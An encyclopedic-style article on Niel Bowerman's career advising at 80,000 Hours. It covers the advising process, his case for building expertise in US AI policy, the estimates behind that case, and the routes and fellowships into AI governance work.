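# Niel Bowerman's career advising for AI safety and AI policy at 80,000 Hours

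## Bowerman's role and how the advising worked

80,000 Hours is a charity that gives free career advice to people who want to work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. Most of its audience knows it through its articles, podcast and job board. A small share of readers also get advising, which the staff called "coaching" until 2018. It consists of free one-on-one calls about their career plans, with introductions and follow-up. Niel Bowerman joined in 2017 as the charity's specialist on AI policy, meaning work on the laws, institutions, agreements and norms that govern artificial intelligence. He has been chief executive since January 2024.

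The advising rests on the view that a shortage of people with the right skills limits progress in the charity's main problem areas more than a shortage of money does. 80,000 Hours (2019) argued this in its review of 2018. Staff call work left undone for lack of such people a "talent gap" or "skill bottleneck". The charity calls the types of career it ranks among the most valuable its "priority paths". These include AI policy and AI technical safety, which is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended and avoid serious harm. When someone moves into a better career partly because of the charity's help, staff record a "plan change" and rate it by the impact they expect it to add.

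More recently, 80,000 Hours (2025) narrowed its main focus to the transition to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Sources set different thresholds for AGI. Bowerman wrote in a forum comment that the staff mainly use a definition from Google DeepMind that requires a system to do as well as at least half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

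### Bowerman's career

Bowerman took a doctorate in climate physics at Oxford and planned to advise governments or charities on climate. According to *Niel Bowerman*, a profile on the 80,000 Hours site, he was a member of President Obama's energy and environment policy team and climate science adviser to the office of the president of the Maldives. He then went to an event held by Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, and was convinced by "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. He considered finance for some months, then decided to work inside effective altruist organisations instead. He helped set up 80,000 Hours, was on its team in 2013, and co-founded the outreach group at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He then became assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre on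 risks to humanity as a whole, where he handled operations, fundraising and the media. The profile lists policy roles in climate before 2017, but none in AI.

He returned to 80,000 Hours in October 2017. At first he worked full-time on AI policy under Peter McIntyre, who ran the advising with Brenton Mayer. Bowerman was still an adviser at the end of 2018. By November 2020 he was director of the one-on-one programme, according to the new staff structure in Todd's *80,000 Hours Annual Review* (2021). 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2022), a job advertisement that closed on 27 February 2022, lists him as director of the one-on-one programme and the job board.

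Bowerman probably took up his next post, director of special projects, between early 2022 and the end of 2023. An older version of 80,000 Hours' *Niel Bowerman* gives him that title under a note headed October 2017, but the title must have been added later, since the charity's review two months afterwards lists him as the AI policy specialist. On his forum profile, he said the role changed from quarter to quarter, and that he spent most of his time on strategy for the whole organisation and less on one-off projects, the job board and operations.

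In January 2024 a five-person committee chose Bowerman as chief executive from three internal candidates and dozens of outsiders. In *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000 Hours*, Wiblin credited him with, among other things, helping the one-on-one team nearly double the number of calls it completed in a typical year. By then Michelle Hutchinson was running that team.

Bowerman's calls with advisees were private, and 80,000 Hours publishes little about any adviser's calls. When a forum user asked for figures on impact, he replied that much of the data contains personal details and that some comes from other people's analyses, which the charity cannot share. The public record therefore consists of an article on US AI policy careers that he published in January 2019, a reading list, his forum posts and comments, and the organisation's reviews. The reviews are the most detailed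 of these sources, but they are written as "we", so a reader can seldom separate his work from his colleagues'.

### The process in 2017

In February 2017 the charity stopped giving workshops and moved its in-person staff to individual calls, because they had noticed the benefits of targeting. The site's profile of AI as a problem area drew about 3,000 unique views a month and ended with an offer of help to anyone who wanted to work on AI safety, which brought in one or two excellent candidates each month. According to 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017), an hour spent with people like these led to more career change than an hour spent on workshops, and to many more of the large changes that the staff cared about most. By June their routine was to agree on a list of priority paths, publish articles and podcasts making the case for them, invite readers to apply for a call, and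 concentrate on the applicants with the best prospects of entering those paths.

Applicants first filled out a form. Staff chose the people they were best placed to help and who had the best chance of entering a priority path, and asked them to write out their plans and questions in advance. The call took 30 to 60 minutes over Skype. The adviser started with the person's main uncertainties, tried to narrow the options, and recommended further reading. The adviser then offered introductions to specialists in the field and pointed out particular job openings and sources of funding. With some people, the adviser kept in touch by email or arranged more meetings. Staff hoped that mentors and others in the effective altruism community would carry on the work afterward. *What will 80,000 Hours provide and not provide* (2020) gives an average of three to four hours of work per person from start to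 finish.

In September 2017, a typical month for that part of the year, the site had 162,640 unique visitors, of whom 3,042 spent at least five minutes on a problem profile or career review. Staff received 225 applications and put 43 of them in "tier 1", their label for roughly the top fifth by likely fit for a priority path. They held calls with 41 people, so a strong applicant that autumn could expect a call. Of 274 tier 1 leads that staff traced over the year, 48 per cent had responded to an appeal on the website and 23 per cent had come through the movement's conferences.

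Selecting applicants was also meant to prevent harm. In the same review, 80,000 Hours worried that its articles might draw unqualified people into fields where newcomers can easily do damage, such as AI policy. Its remedies were to filter applicants better, put more weight on expertise, and be franker in its articles about ways of causing harm.

### Where the advisers pointed people

More than half of the technical safety plan changes in 2017 followed a similar course. The person was in their early or mid twenties, had studied a quantitative subject at university, and had heard of effective altruism but was not active in it. They had read the 80,000 Hours pages on AI safety, found them more concrete about next steps than anything else available, and applied for advising. On the call, the adviser helped them compare their fit for safety research with their fit for other options. The adviser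 then gave them a reading list (the 80,000 Hours AI safety syllabus or the bibliography of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley) and introduced them to mentors, including a doctoral student in Montreal who had interned at the Future of Humanity Institute.

Most of them went to graduate school next. By 80,000 Hours' own count, over 15 people were there, aiming to do technical safety research, because of its help. One had published a safety paper and three more were writing one. Most were still in training, and many were building what 80,000 Hours calls career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that let a person do more later.

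The policy cases were fewer and more varied. Two people already working in government planned to focus more on AI safety after reading the site's AI policy guide and talking to staff. Three others, at leading universities, switched their focus to AI policy or strategy and were soon working with established figures such as the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Two of those three had decided on doctorates, in law and in political science. Bowerman can have contributed little to these changes, because he arrived in October and the reporting year ended in November. McIntyre and Mayer gave most of the advice.

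For what Bowerman himself recommended, the best evidence is his undated *AI policy and security/safety introductory reading list*, which he made public and marked with up to three stars for priority. He gave three stars to:

- the charity's profile of AI as a problem;
- two newsletters, Jack Clark's Import AI and one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank;
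- an essay by Dafoe on how work in AI governance could make a difference;
- an OpenAI article on why responsible development needs cooperation on safety;
- Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*;
- his own article on US AI policy careers.

The policy part has thirteen entries and the technical part has six. The policy entries lean towards security, with several on China, military AI and nuclear risk. He also expected policy people to learn some of the technology, and further down he included an introductory machine learning list and an online course on neural networks, each with one star. He described an older guide to AI policy careers as somewhat out of date but still valuable. The list shows what he thought a beginner should read, but not how he weighed one person's options against another's, which is most of an adviser's work.

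The closest published example of how the advising worked is the case of Cullen, whose adviser was McIntyre, not Bowerman. Cullen was a Harvard law student who was already interested in effective altruism and was considering corporate law as a way of earning to give, environmental law, or prison law. After Cullen applied for advice in 2017, McIntyre suggested that AI policy might be a good fit and introduced Cullen to several people in the field. Those introductions led to an internship at the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute, followed by a job offer. When 80,000 Hours wrote up the case, Cullen was working there part-time and intended to join OpenAI as a policy researcher after graduating.

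According to this account, McIntyre suggested an option that Cullen had not considered and provided a handful of names. Both the charity and Cullen thought the move would have been quite unlikely without this help. That is a judgement about what would otherwise have happened, and it appeared in a document written partly for donors, who would naturally be shown the strongest examples. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the efforts of many other people were necessary in such cases and that an introduction often leads to further guidance from somebody else.

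The same review has two more short case histories. Cassidy, a medical doctor, moved into research on biological risks after advice from McIntyre and Mayer. Michael Page, who was earning to give in law, left because of an article on talent gaps, took a management job at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and then held AI policy posts at OpenAI and CSET. Page's story involves no adviser, and Bowerman does not appear in any of the three case histories.

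### Who got a place

By the start of 2018, more people wanted advising than the staff could handle. They closed applications, promoted the service less on the site, and asked people to join a waiting list. 80,000 Hours reported that 3,800 people signed up over the year and that more than 1,000 were still waiting on 1 December. The advisers spoke to 217 people in the same period.

Capacity had not grown as planned, partly because the charity unexpectedly lost a staff member, whom it did not name, for over six months. This may have been McIntyre, who writes on his website that he left partway through his time there to help set up a trading firm, Alameda Research, and rejoined in 2018. After his return, he spent most of his time on headhunting, which meant finding candidates for particular organisations. That left Bowerman and Hutchinson, who had joined during the year, as the only two advisers.

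A typical tier 1 applicant in 2018 might have studied computer science at one of the world's top 20 universities, read the charity's material on AI safety, and wanted help moving into a relevant graduate programme. The more impressive applicants included a postdoctoral economist at a leading school and two tenured professors. Staff estimated that about a tenth of the people on the waiting list met the tier 1 standard. Even if that estimate covers only those still waiting in December, it means about a hundred strong applicants, or nearly half a year's calls at the 2018 rate.

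In 2019 a reader asked on a public forum why 80,000 Hours planned to hire only two more advisers. The reader estimated that if two advisers could see about 200 people a year, four could see 400, which was still far short of demand. (The estimate is rough, since Hutchinson had not been there all year.) Most of the answer was already in the review. 80,000 Hours thought it could manage about five hires a year across all its teams. Hiring many fewer people would keep the organisation from growing, while hiring many more would take up most of its managers' time and put the culture of a staff of about a dozen at risk. The charity also estimated that keeping one adviser supplied with good applicants over the long run required another person writing and researching, a tenth of someone in operations and a fifth of a manager, so each year of advising took about 2.3 years of work in total.

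This reasonably explains why the team could not quadruple, but it is a less convincing reason to stop at two. The charity admitted in the same passage that its surplus of tier 1 applicants made an extra adviser cheaper for the time being. It also acknowledged that the right pace of hiring was a very difficult question, which staff constantly debated. Growth was slow, and about 200 people received advice in 2019, slightly fewer than the year before.

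### The specialist experiment

Bowerman's original position tested a different way for 80,000 Hours to expand. In 2017, its advisers were generalists who had to know something about every priority path. Under the plan in that year's review, two or three generalists would hold the first conversations, help people decide on a field, and pass them to a specialist who worked only on that field. 80,000 Hours started with AI policy because it considered it one of the most important and most neglected areas. If the arrangement worked, the charity could hire specialists for many of its other paths.

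As a specialist, Bowerman had to find the most pressing talent gaps in AI policy and fill them, as well as give expert advice. He would therefore start from a vacant role as often as from a person seeking advice. The charity compared this to a foundation's grantmaker allocating money within a field, and said it wanted to be the "Open Philanthropy of careers", after the foundation that was then its biggest funder. In the longer version of the plan, a qualified person who had settled on a field would become a fellow of the charity. Fellows would meet one another, get continuing help from a specialist, and hear about particular jobs and scholarships, until each had a leading role in their area.

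Fourteen months after Bowerman arrived, 80,000 Hours said it expected specialist advising and headhunting to be at least as effective as ordinary advising at producing the larger plan changes, but that it had only preliminary data. By the charity's own estimate, about two years passed, on average, between a person's first use of the website and a large plan change, so few of the people Bowerman had advised could have completed one. The staff were confident enough to continue the experiment into 2019, and said they might hire a second specialist, for AI technical safety, if they found the right candidate.

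When Todd later listed the charity's programmes for 2020, he named advising and headhunting but no specialist service, and he gave no further verdict on the experiment. He did report that the charity had merged advising and headhunting into a single team because they had begun to overlap significantly, and had put Bowerman in charge. Such overlap would be expected if an AI policy adviser spends his days matching people to openings. The most likely explanation is that the specialist role was absorbed into the merged team once Bowerman was running it, though nobody at the charity seems to have explained the decision publicly.

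Headhunting later lapsed, and 80,000 Hours restarted it between 2023 and mid-2025 under the name "sourcing". According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026), the one-on-one team is now called career services and consists of advising, the job board and headhunting. This structure divides the work by type of service, whereas the 2017 plan would have divided it by field.

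## Why he urged people to build expertise in US AI policy

80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* is the fullest public statement of Bowerman's advice. He published it in January 2019, fifteen months into his specialist post, under the title *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*. He argued that a significant number of people, mainly Americans, should prepare to work on how the US government handles advanced AI, because a few of them might face a decisive moment and could then matter a great deal, even though most never would.

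On 80,000 Hours' podcast in early 2019, Bowerman said he wrote the article because people kept asking him why the US government was such an important place to work and how to get into such a career. He relied mostly on conversations for evidence. When 80,000 Hours announced the article on a forum, it listed the people he had spoken to: three senior government officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers, several academics and nonprofit staff who had advised government, researchers at AI companies and universities, and experts from foundations. The list does not mention anyone who had tried and failed to enter government, or who had left disappointed, so the interviews probably gave a rosier picture of the career than a sample including such people would have.

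80,000 Hours revised the article in July 2023. Its topic page, *Long-term AI policy*, still credits only Bowerman, but the charity did not say who made the changes, and both versions are written as "we". It is therefore safer to treat wording added in 2023 as the organisation's view than as Bowerman's own.

The revision made the problem sound more serious and the individual's prospects slightly worse. It added "potentially catastrophic risks" to the opening sentence. It also changed "a chance" that the career would have little social impact in the 2019 text to "a significant chance" in 2023, and room for hundreds of people to "potentially" room for hundreds. A sentence from 2019, preserved in an extract on the donors' website Giving Compass, said that the charity had seen little sign of governments engaging with the more speculative, long-term risks. The 2023 text omits it and instead quotes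 President Biden and Senator Schumer on the need to act on AI.

### The steps of the argument

The revised article starts with competition between companies or countries developing advanced AI. Each may see an advantage in getting ahead, and so has a reason to spend less on safety and more on making systems powerful. All of them might be better off if everyone took more care, but none wants to be the only one to slow down. The article calls this a coordination problem. A race can begin even when nobody wants one, because each side may misread what the other is doing. According to the article, governments could help prevent such a race, but they could also make it worse.

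The US government is likely to be involved in AI because of its size and powers. It can tax, regulate, bring antitrust cases and require companies to put government contracts first. Its armed forces have long relied on having better technology than their rivals, and they now look to AI to keep that lead. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, complained on the podcast that the 2019 article had too little about defence and intelligence careers. Bowerman largely agreed. He expected national security bodies to settle much of US AI policy, but thought the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science mattered more in Britain.

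He also agreed with Clark that many more people should go into government. He said OpenAI already had plenty of staff thinking about the long term, while elections left policymakers little room to do so. The 2023 article nevertheless recommends a policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington, at least to begin with. The two views are compatible, since an extra person may be more useful in government overall but still be wise to start at a company.

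The article bases its claim that individuals can make a difference inside government on officials' own stories. Most of the mid-level and senior employees interviewed could name a large positive effect they had had, such as saving hundreds of millions of dollars. 80,000 Hours could not check these accounts, but said they showed at least that officials felt influential. The officials also said they had more often done good by stopping a policy that would have caused unintended harm than by starting something new. More generally, the article argues that elected politicians have to cover every subject, so they depend on specialists for priorities and strategy as well as for carrying out decisions.

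The article then argues that such specialists are scarce in AI, and that a government career is a reasonable choice even if the work on AI policy doesn't succeed. Someone who has learned to manage people and work with many interested parties can move to biosecurity, work on preventing war between great powers, or take a job outside government. These options make failure less damaging, which matters because failure is likely to be common, according to the article.

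### The estimate of 200 people

The July 2023 text explains where "hundreds" comes from. 80,000 Hours guessed that at least 20 senior offices would be involved in advanced AI, and wanted at least one well-informed senior person for each. It supposed that a typical entrant had about a 10 per cent chance of reaching a senior role. The number of entrants needed is the number of posts divided by that chance:

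20 ÷ 0.10 = 200

If the chance is 5 per cent, 400 people are needed, and if it is 20 per cent, 100 are needed. Doubling the number of offices would double these figures. The estimate shows that a dozen people would be too few, but it is too rough to tell whether 100 or 400 are needed.

The calculation also gives only the average result. If 200 people each had an independent 10 per cent chance, 20 would reach senior posts on average, but the group would fall short of 20 a little under half the time. The calculation leaves out turnover too. Officials leave, and political appointees usually go when a new president takes office, so keeping 20 posts filled requires a steady supply of candidates. A person may also rise to a senior job in an office that has nothing to do with AI. If half of those promoted did so, the number of entrants needed would double.

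The estimate also gives no value to the 180 people who never reach the top, which lowers it. 80,000 Hours' 2026 career review, *AI policy in the US government*, argues that even fairly junior staff can make a big difference, because decision makers often defer to them. The 2023 article acknowledges that the estimate ignores what entrants could have done elsewhere, and that each extra person adds less than the one before, but it judges that the field was a long way from having too many people. It also expresses hope for an academic field of dozens or perhaps hundreds of people studying AI policy.

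### Budgets and the odds of promotion

The article suggests how much influence one official might have by dividing the discretionary federal budget (the part Congress sets each year) by the number of people at various levels. The Senior Executive Service (SES) is the layer of about 7,000 senior posts just below the political appointees. The last column below repeats the division with the budget figure from the article's main text.

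| Group | Number of people | Published budget per person | Using $1.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employees, except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | about $520,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | about $3.2 million |
| SES and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million |

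Every row of the published column implies a total of about $1.7 trillion (for example, 4,000 appointees times $425 million), but the figure in the text is $1.2 trillion. According to a footnote, the budget had risen to $1.7 trillion in 2022, so apparently somebody updated the table but not the text. The error does not affect the argument, which depends only on the rough scale.

The double counting matters more, because each row assigns the entire budget to one group, so the same dollar appears under the appointee, the senior civil servant and the junior analyst. 80,000 Hours acknowledged this and called the figures more of an upper bound. It also guessed that the method underestimates senior people's influence, which is hard to reconcile with an upper bound unless it meant the few most powerful people within a group. In a footnote elsewhere, it concedes that very few of the 4,000 appointees'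 jobs involve AI. The article's claim that much of an official's influence has little to do with money is more convincing. Negotiating an agreement on AI safety, for instance, might cost almost nothing.

The article estimates the chance of promotion using what it calls a very simplistic model, in which only employees in Washington enter the SES and the average employee spends 6 per cent of a career in it. Since nobody spends a whole career in the SES, more than 6 per cent of people must get in, and 80,000 Hours guessed that its readers' chances were above 6 per cent too. If those who got in stayed for a third of their careers, for example, the chance would be 18 per cent.

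The article does not show how the 6 per cent was calculated, and dividing its 7,000 SES posts by its 370,000 Washington employees gives only about 2 per cent. Reaching 6 per cent would require fewer than 120,000 employees, so the model may be based on a narrower definition of Washington. If the share is 2 per cent and the third of a career is unchanged, the chance of promotion falls to about 6 per cent and the estimate of 200 entrants rises to more than 300. 80,000 Hours thought that graduates of top law and policy schools would do better than average, but said it had no data on this, only received wisdom in Washington.

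### The high-risk, high-reward objection

The article concedes that the typical person who takes its advice will probably have little social impact. To have a large effect, someone has to be in the right part of government when a decision arises, judge correctly what to do, and already have the relevant expertise. AI must also turn out to have major dangers or benefits. The coordination problems must be solvable, but not so easily that they would be solved anyway. There must also be "critical junctures", a term in political science for moments when a choice sets a course that is hard to change later. The odds shrink quickly with so many conditions. If all six were independent and each had an even chance, they would all hold about one time in 64, though they are not really independent.

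Timing is particularly difficult because promotion in government is slow and nobody knows years in advance which office will control an issue. International agreement may also be impossible. According to the article, global carbon emissions were still rising after about three decades of climate talks. Its counterexample is the Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989 and sharply cut the gases that damage the ozone layer, though those gases were far cheaper to replace than fossil fuels. AI might be easier to manage than the climate if only a few companies or countries can build the most advanced systems.

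80,000 Hours replies that a small chance of a very large benefit can be worth more than a near-certain small one. That answers the complaint that success is improbable, but it does not show that the effect would be good. In the article, 80,000 Hours admits that it is often unclear whether an action in government helps or harms on balance, and that it does not know how much concern for the long term would improve someone's decisions over those of a typical talented official. High stakes magnify the effects of mistakes as well as those of good decisions. If a newcomer's judgement is only slightly better than that of whoever would otherwise have had the job, the expected benefit is a small difference between two large and uncertain quantities. The officials' remarks about blocking harmful policies help the argument, because recognising a plainly bad proposal takes less foresight than designing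 a good one.

The reply is also more persuasive for a charity that advises many people than for any one of them, because some of 200 entrants will probably be promoted even if most are not. But if there are no critical junctures, or no agreement is possible, all 200 will be disappointed. The article doesn't estimate the size of the potential benefit, and someone choosing technical safety research could appeal to the same high stakes. The expected-value argument therefore gives a suitable person good reason to consider US AI policy, but it doesn't show that this is the best option.

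### Washington's control of frontier models

Some sceptics doubted the premise about government because companies were leading AI development and the armed forces could simply buy what they needed. Companies still lead in 2026, but the US government now influences which models they can release. In June President Trump signed an executive order creating a nominally voluntary testing programme for the most advanced models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative policy staff, called it a compulsory licensing system in practice. That month the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its model Fable. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the administration knew that Anthropic could comply only by cutting off everyone. Fable returned on 1 July. Also in June,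 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request.

The 2023 article identified an important issue three years early by listing a possible licensing regime among the subjects most worth working on, but it was less successful in predicting how it would arrive. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the administration's approach as rule by broad executive discretion. When Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the government's testing framework covered and who had seen it, the government had still not published it. Such a system gives most power to political appointees and security officials. That fits Bowerman's remarks on national security and the 2023 article's view that appointees have the most influence, but it leaves less scope for ordinary civil servants, which is what most entrants would become.

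It also came early for anyone who had followed his advice from the start. An American who read the article in January 2019 and began a two-year master's degree that autumn would have had about five years in government by June 2026, rarely long enough to reach a senior post. 80,000 Hours has since changed its emphasis and now directs readers of the old article to *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from November 2025. The guide suggests that people who expect the most important decisions within three to five years should work on AI sooner, perhaps as congressional staff, who can often advance faster.

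### Which people are in short supply

In 2023 the evidence for a talent gap was largely anecdotal. Senior people in government and AI companies had told 80,000 Hours that they struggled to hire, and speakers at every national security and technology conference its staff attended had complained about the lack of expertise. The article said that much of this demand was probably for engineers, but that there also seemed to be demand for people with both policy and technical knowledge.

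Bowerman had some evidence from his own recruiting. *Fill out this census* (80,000 Hours, Bowerman and colleagues, 2022) invited anyone who might ever work on improving humanity's long-term prospects to add their details to a list for employers and funders. Organisations had been requesting such a list for years, and the announcement described hiring as a big bottleneck. In a comment, Bowerman said he was getting many requests for help with jobs in Washington, Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area. About 3,000 people had responded by August 2022. However, the census covered every kind of long-term work, so it cannot show how short of people AI policy was.

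There is now better evidence that Congress lacks AI expertise. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026), Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation described a shortage of technical talent, especially on the right. He said staffers come to him because their boss wants to do something on AI but has given them no further direction. Congress's own Office of Technology Assessment wrote some 750 reports over 23 years before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. A newer team at the Government Accountability Office has grown from 49 staff to more than 100, but Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute called it only "better than nothing". Company briefings fill much of the gap. Lawmakers' offices also lack direct experience with advanced AI. In *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, McDaniel (2026) reported that Senate offices may use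 chatbots but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate.

These reports support Bowerman's premise that government lacks expertise, but also suggest that recruiting willing candidates will not be enough. Kosar complained that Congress could hire its own experts but does not seem to want to. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, likewise called on Congress to rebuild its technical staff. Until Congress pays for more posts, additional candidates will partly compete with one another. Fellowships can place some of them in the meantime. People who follow hiring in AI safety guess that governance fellowships of all kinds now train several hundred people a year. If so, one year's intake may exceed the article's total estimate of 200, though many of those fellows will never work for the US government.

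People also disagree about what kind of person the field needs most. Some campaigners for AI safety laws estimate that US AI governance has about three researchers for every advocate, and think the ratio should be reversed. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, and there is little public data on hiring in the field. The available data suggests a need for experienced political operators and for people who understand both the technology and policy. In its 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours instead emphasizes carrying out policy, which it argues is often a bigger bottleneck than thinking of it. Its example is the opioid crisis. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl kept pushing deaths up through 2022.

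## Skills, entry routes and the choice between policy and technical work

Even if the US government needs more people who understand AI, a particular reader may be better suited to something else. In the 2023 text of Bowerman's article, 80,000 Hours gives several rules for deciding who should do what. They appear in different parts of the article, but in order they amount to four questions:

1. Could the person get into a top-10 computer science doctorate to work on machine learning? If so, they should consider AI technical safety.
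2. Does the person have an offer of a policy job at a leading AI company? If so, they should usually take it, and perhaps move into government later.
3. Is the person a US citizen who would do well in government? If so, they should build towards a senior post in the executive branch or Congress.
4. If none of these applies, could the person work at a think tank, in academia or for their own country's government?

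Because the 2023 revision may have changed them, the rules are best treated as the organisation's advice and not as Bowerman's own.

The article hardly explains the rule about doctorates. The likely reason is that few people can do machine learning research at that level, while many more could do policy work. In its 2017 review, 80,000 Hours also called technical safety the most urgent area where it could contribute. But the article also gives a reason to choose policy, which is that people worried about advanced AI have historically paid less attention to it than to technical problems. It adds that someone with both technical expertise and the skills to navigate government could be very valuable in policy. A strong computer scientist therefore has reason to try safety research before ruling it out, but doesn't have to stay in it. The 2017 review suggested a machine learning master's as a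 trial, since it leaves a person in a good position if research doesn't suit them.

The choice has also widened. By September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed nine AI-focused paths, including security, hardware, advocacy and grantmaking.

Most federal jobs require citizenship. 80,000 Hours told foreigners in 2019 that some of the best long-term US posts would not be open to them. The 2023 article softened this to "much harder for you to get", and also suggests joining the British civil service or specialising in China and AI. The 80,000 Hours 2026 review of government work says that many think tanks hire non-citizens and that some congressional jobs are open to green card holders. When a reader asked about the European Union in 2019, an unsigned reply on the forum called AI policy work there valuable, but said that few of the top AI companies were in the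 EU.

### Starting at an AI company

The advice to begin at a company is the most contentious of the four rules. 80,000 Hours named Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Intel and OpenAI, and gave five reasons for starting there rather than in Washington. The companies had more immediate influence on how AI developed. They had fewer senior people, so each probably had more say. Their policy staff learned more about AI than they would almost anywhere else, and were less likely to have to work for years on unimportant problems before being promoted. They could also move into government fairly easily afterwards.

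The reasons about learning are the strongest. Those about influence are weaker, because a company's policy staff are paid to represent their employer, which may oppose rules the staff would like to see. The claim that companies matter more than government is also less convincing now that the US government affects which models companies can release. Elsewhere in the same article, 80,000 Hours says that working inside key governments is more neglected than working at the top companies.

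A more basic objection is that joining a leading AI company may help it race. Careful, well-regarded staff make a company more attractive to recruits and more credible to regulators, even if they joined to slow it down. Salary, shares and friendships can then make it harder to leave or to support strict regulation. The usual reply is that the company will fill the post anyway, so it's better for a cautious person to have it, and that people who have worked at one of these companies will later write better rules. The strength of that reply depends on who else would have taken the job and how much freedom it allows. The article makes only the case for joining, although it warns at length about races between companies.

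In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours no longer tells people who want to work in government to start at a company. It lists company jobs as one way to show expertise, along with technical degrees, courses and fellowships. That seems a sounder reason to recommend company jobs, since a company is a good place to learn about AI whether or not it is a good place to influence AI.

### Who is suited to government

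The article recommends expertise in a subject relevant to AI policy, but 80,000 Hours was unsure which subjects would prove most valuable. It suggests subjects including international relations, law, economics, cybersecurity and chip manufacturing. Few senior decision makers in the US government have a technical background, so people who can explain technical matters in plain language are useful. Interviewees described scientists who became responsible for important issues outside their field simply because colleagues assumed they knew the most about anything technical. This gives newcomers early influence and many opportunities to make mistakes.

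Relationships matter at least as much. One official said appearing extroverted at a first meeting was key to building a network. The 2026 review says someone trying to enter a new part of the Washington policy world might have 20 to 30 informal coffee meetings. It advises people who find the city's culture of networking and status draining to consider research instead. Officials sometimes have to carry out plans they disagree with, and people who want rapid promotion often work up to 80 hours a week for much less than companies pay.

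Good judgement is harder to assess in advance, and the article offers no test for it. According to the article, the most valuable contribution may be to notice a policy trap early, because once it is obvious it is often too late to avoid. This takes detailed knowledge and good calibration, meaning that a person's confidence matches how often they are right.

Officials must remember where they learned each piece of confidential information and keep it from anyone outside its intended audience, and the article recommends practising this early. Many national security jobs also require a clearance, so 80,000 Hours advises people to keep a record of ten years' worth of addresses and foreign travel dates. Recent drug use, dual citizenship or many close friendships with foreign citizens can make a clearance harder to get.

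The 2026 review puts more weight than the 2023 article did on knowing how government works, and less on foresight, because 80,000 Hours now thinks that implementation is often scarcer than ideas. This knowledge includes which agency does what, who the key staff are, how a bill passes, and what is politically possible in a given month. Someone who can draft a rule that holds up, or get two agencies to agree on it, may now be a better candidate than someone with original ideas about AI.

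Dickens, in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, reached a related conclusion from a survey of 77 organisations that the research group Rethink Priorities commissioned. He found that the field neglects policy advocacy and communication focused on implementation. His finding is mainly about persuading governments to act, whereas 80,000 Hours is also concerned with the drafting and negotiation that follow. Both are reasons not to train only more policy researchers.

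### The ranked routes

In the 2023 article, 80,000 Hours ranks seven ways to start. It calls the ranking highly uncertain and heavily dependent on the person and the job.

1. Policy work or machine learning research at a leading AI company.
2. A prestigious fellowship that comes with a job in government.
3. Graduate study spent mainly on policy questions about advanced AI.
4. A job at a think tank, usually in Washington.
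5. An internship or staff job in Congress, with the aim of joining a committee's staff.
6. A prestigious master's or law degree, then a job in a federal agency.
7. Contract work for DARPA or IARPA, which fund ambitious research for the military and the intelligence agencies. Contractors often go on to become programme managers, who frequently run projects worth more than $10 million a year.

According to the article, a job in Congress is preferable to a graduate-entry job in a federal agency because people learn more there and make better connections. Most staff begin in one lawmaker's office, where they handle many subjects. Committee posts are harder to get, but committee staff are more involved in writing laws.

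80,000 Hours advises against entry-level jobs in the executive branch because it is very difficult to rise from the bottom. A law degree or a relevant master's lets a person start higher up. The 2026 review repeats this advice, except for people who already have a lot of relevant experience from outside government. It also says junior staff have real influence, so slow promotion seems to be the main problem, and an unusually well-placed junior job could be worth taking.

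The article also advises against joining the military as a way into AI policy, because recruits have many ranks to climb, face many competitors, and do no AI-related work at first. It views people already in the forces differently, particularly graduates of an elite academy such as West Point and officers at O-3 (army captain) or above.

Officials also recommended finding someone who is rising quickly, earning their trust, and becoming indispensable to them, a tactic that works on several of these routes. They thought this could lead to influence faster than almost anything else. It depends a lot on luck, and the officials who suggested it were presumably those who had succeeded with it or something similar.

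### Which programmes still exist

The article's first example of a fellowship was the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which brought people with new advanced degrees into federal agencies. President Trump ordered an end to it in February 2025, according to a notice from OPM, the federal personnel agency. The government dismissed hundreds of fellows or put them on leave, according to Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025). Taking an expensive master's in the hope of a federal job is now riskier. An early version of 80,000 Hours' 2026 review still mentioned the programme as a way into White House offices, but a later version removed it.

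Three of the other fellowships are still running:

- The American Association for the Advancement of Science takes people with science doctorates or engineering master's degrees. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) gives a class of 148 for 2025–26, with 102 in the executive branch and 38 in Congress. The programme continues in 2026–27.
- TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* announced 15 fellows for 2026. The 2023 article recommended it for mid-career professionals, but it now has an early-career track too. Applications for January 2028 open in summer 2027, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*.
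- The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in agencies, Congress and think tanks. Applications for its 2027 group closed on 30 August 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

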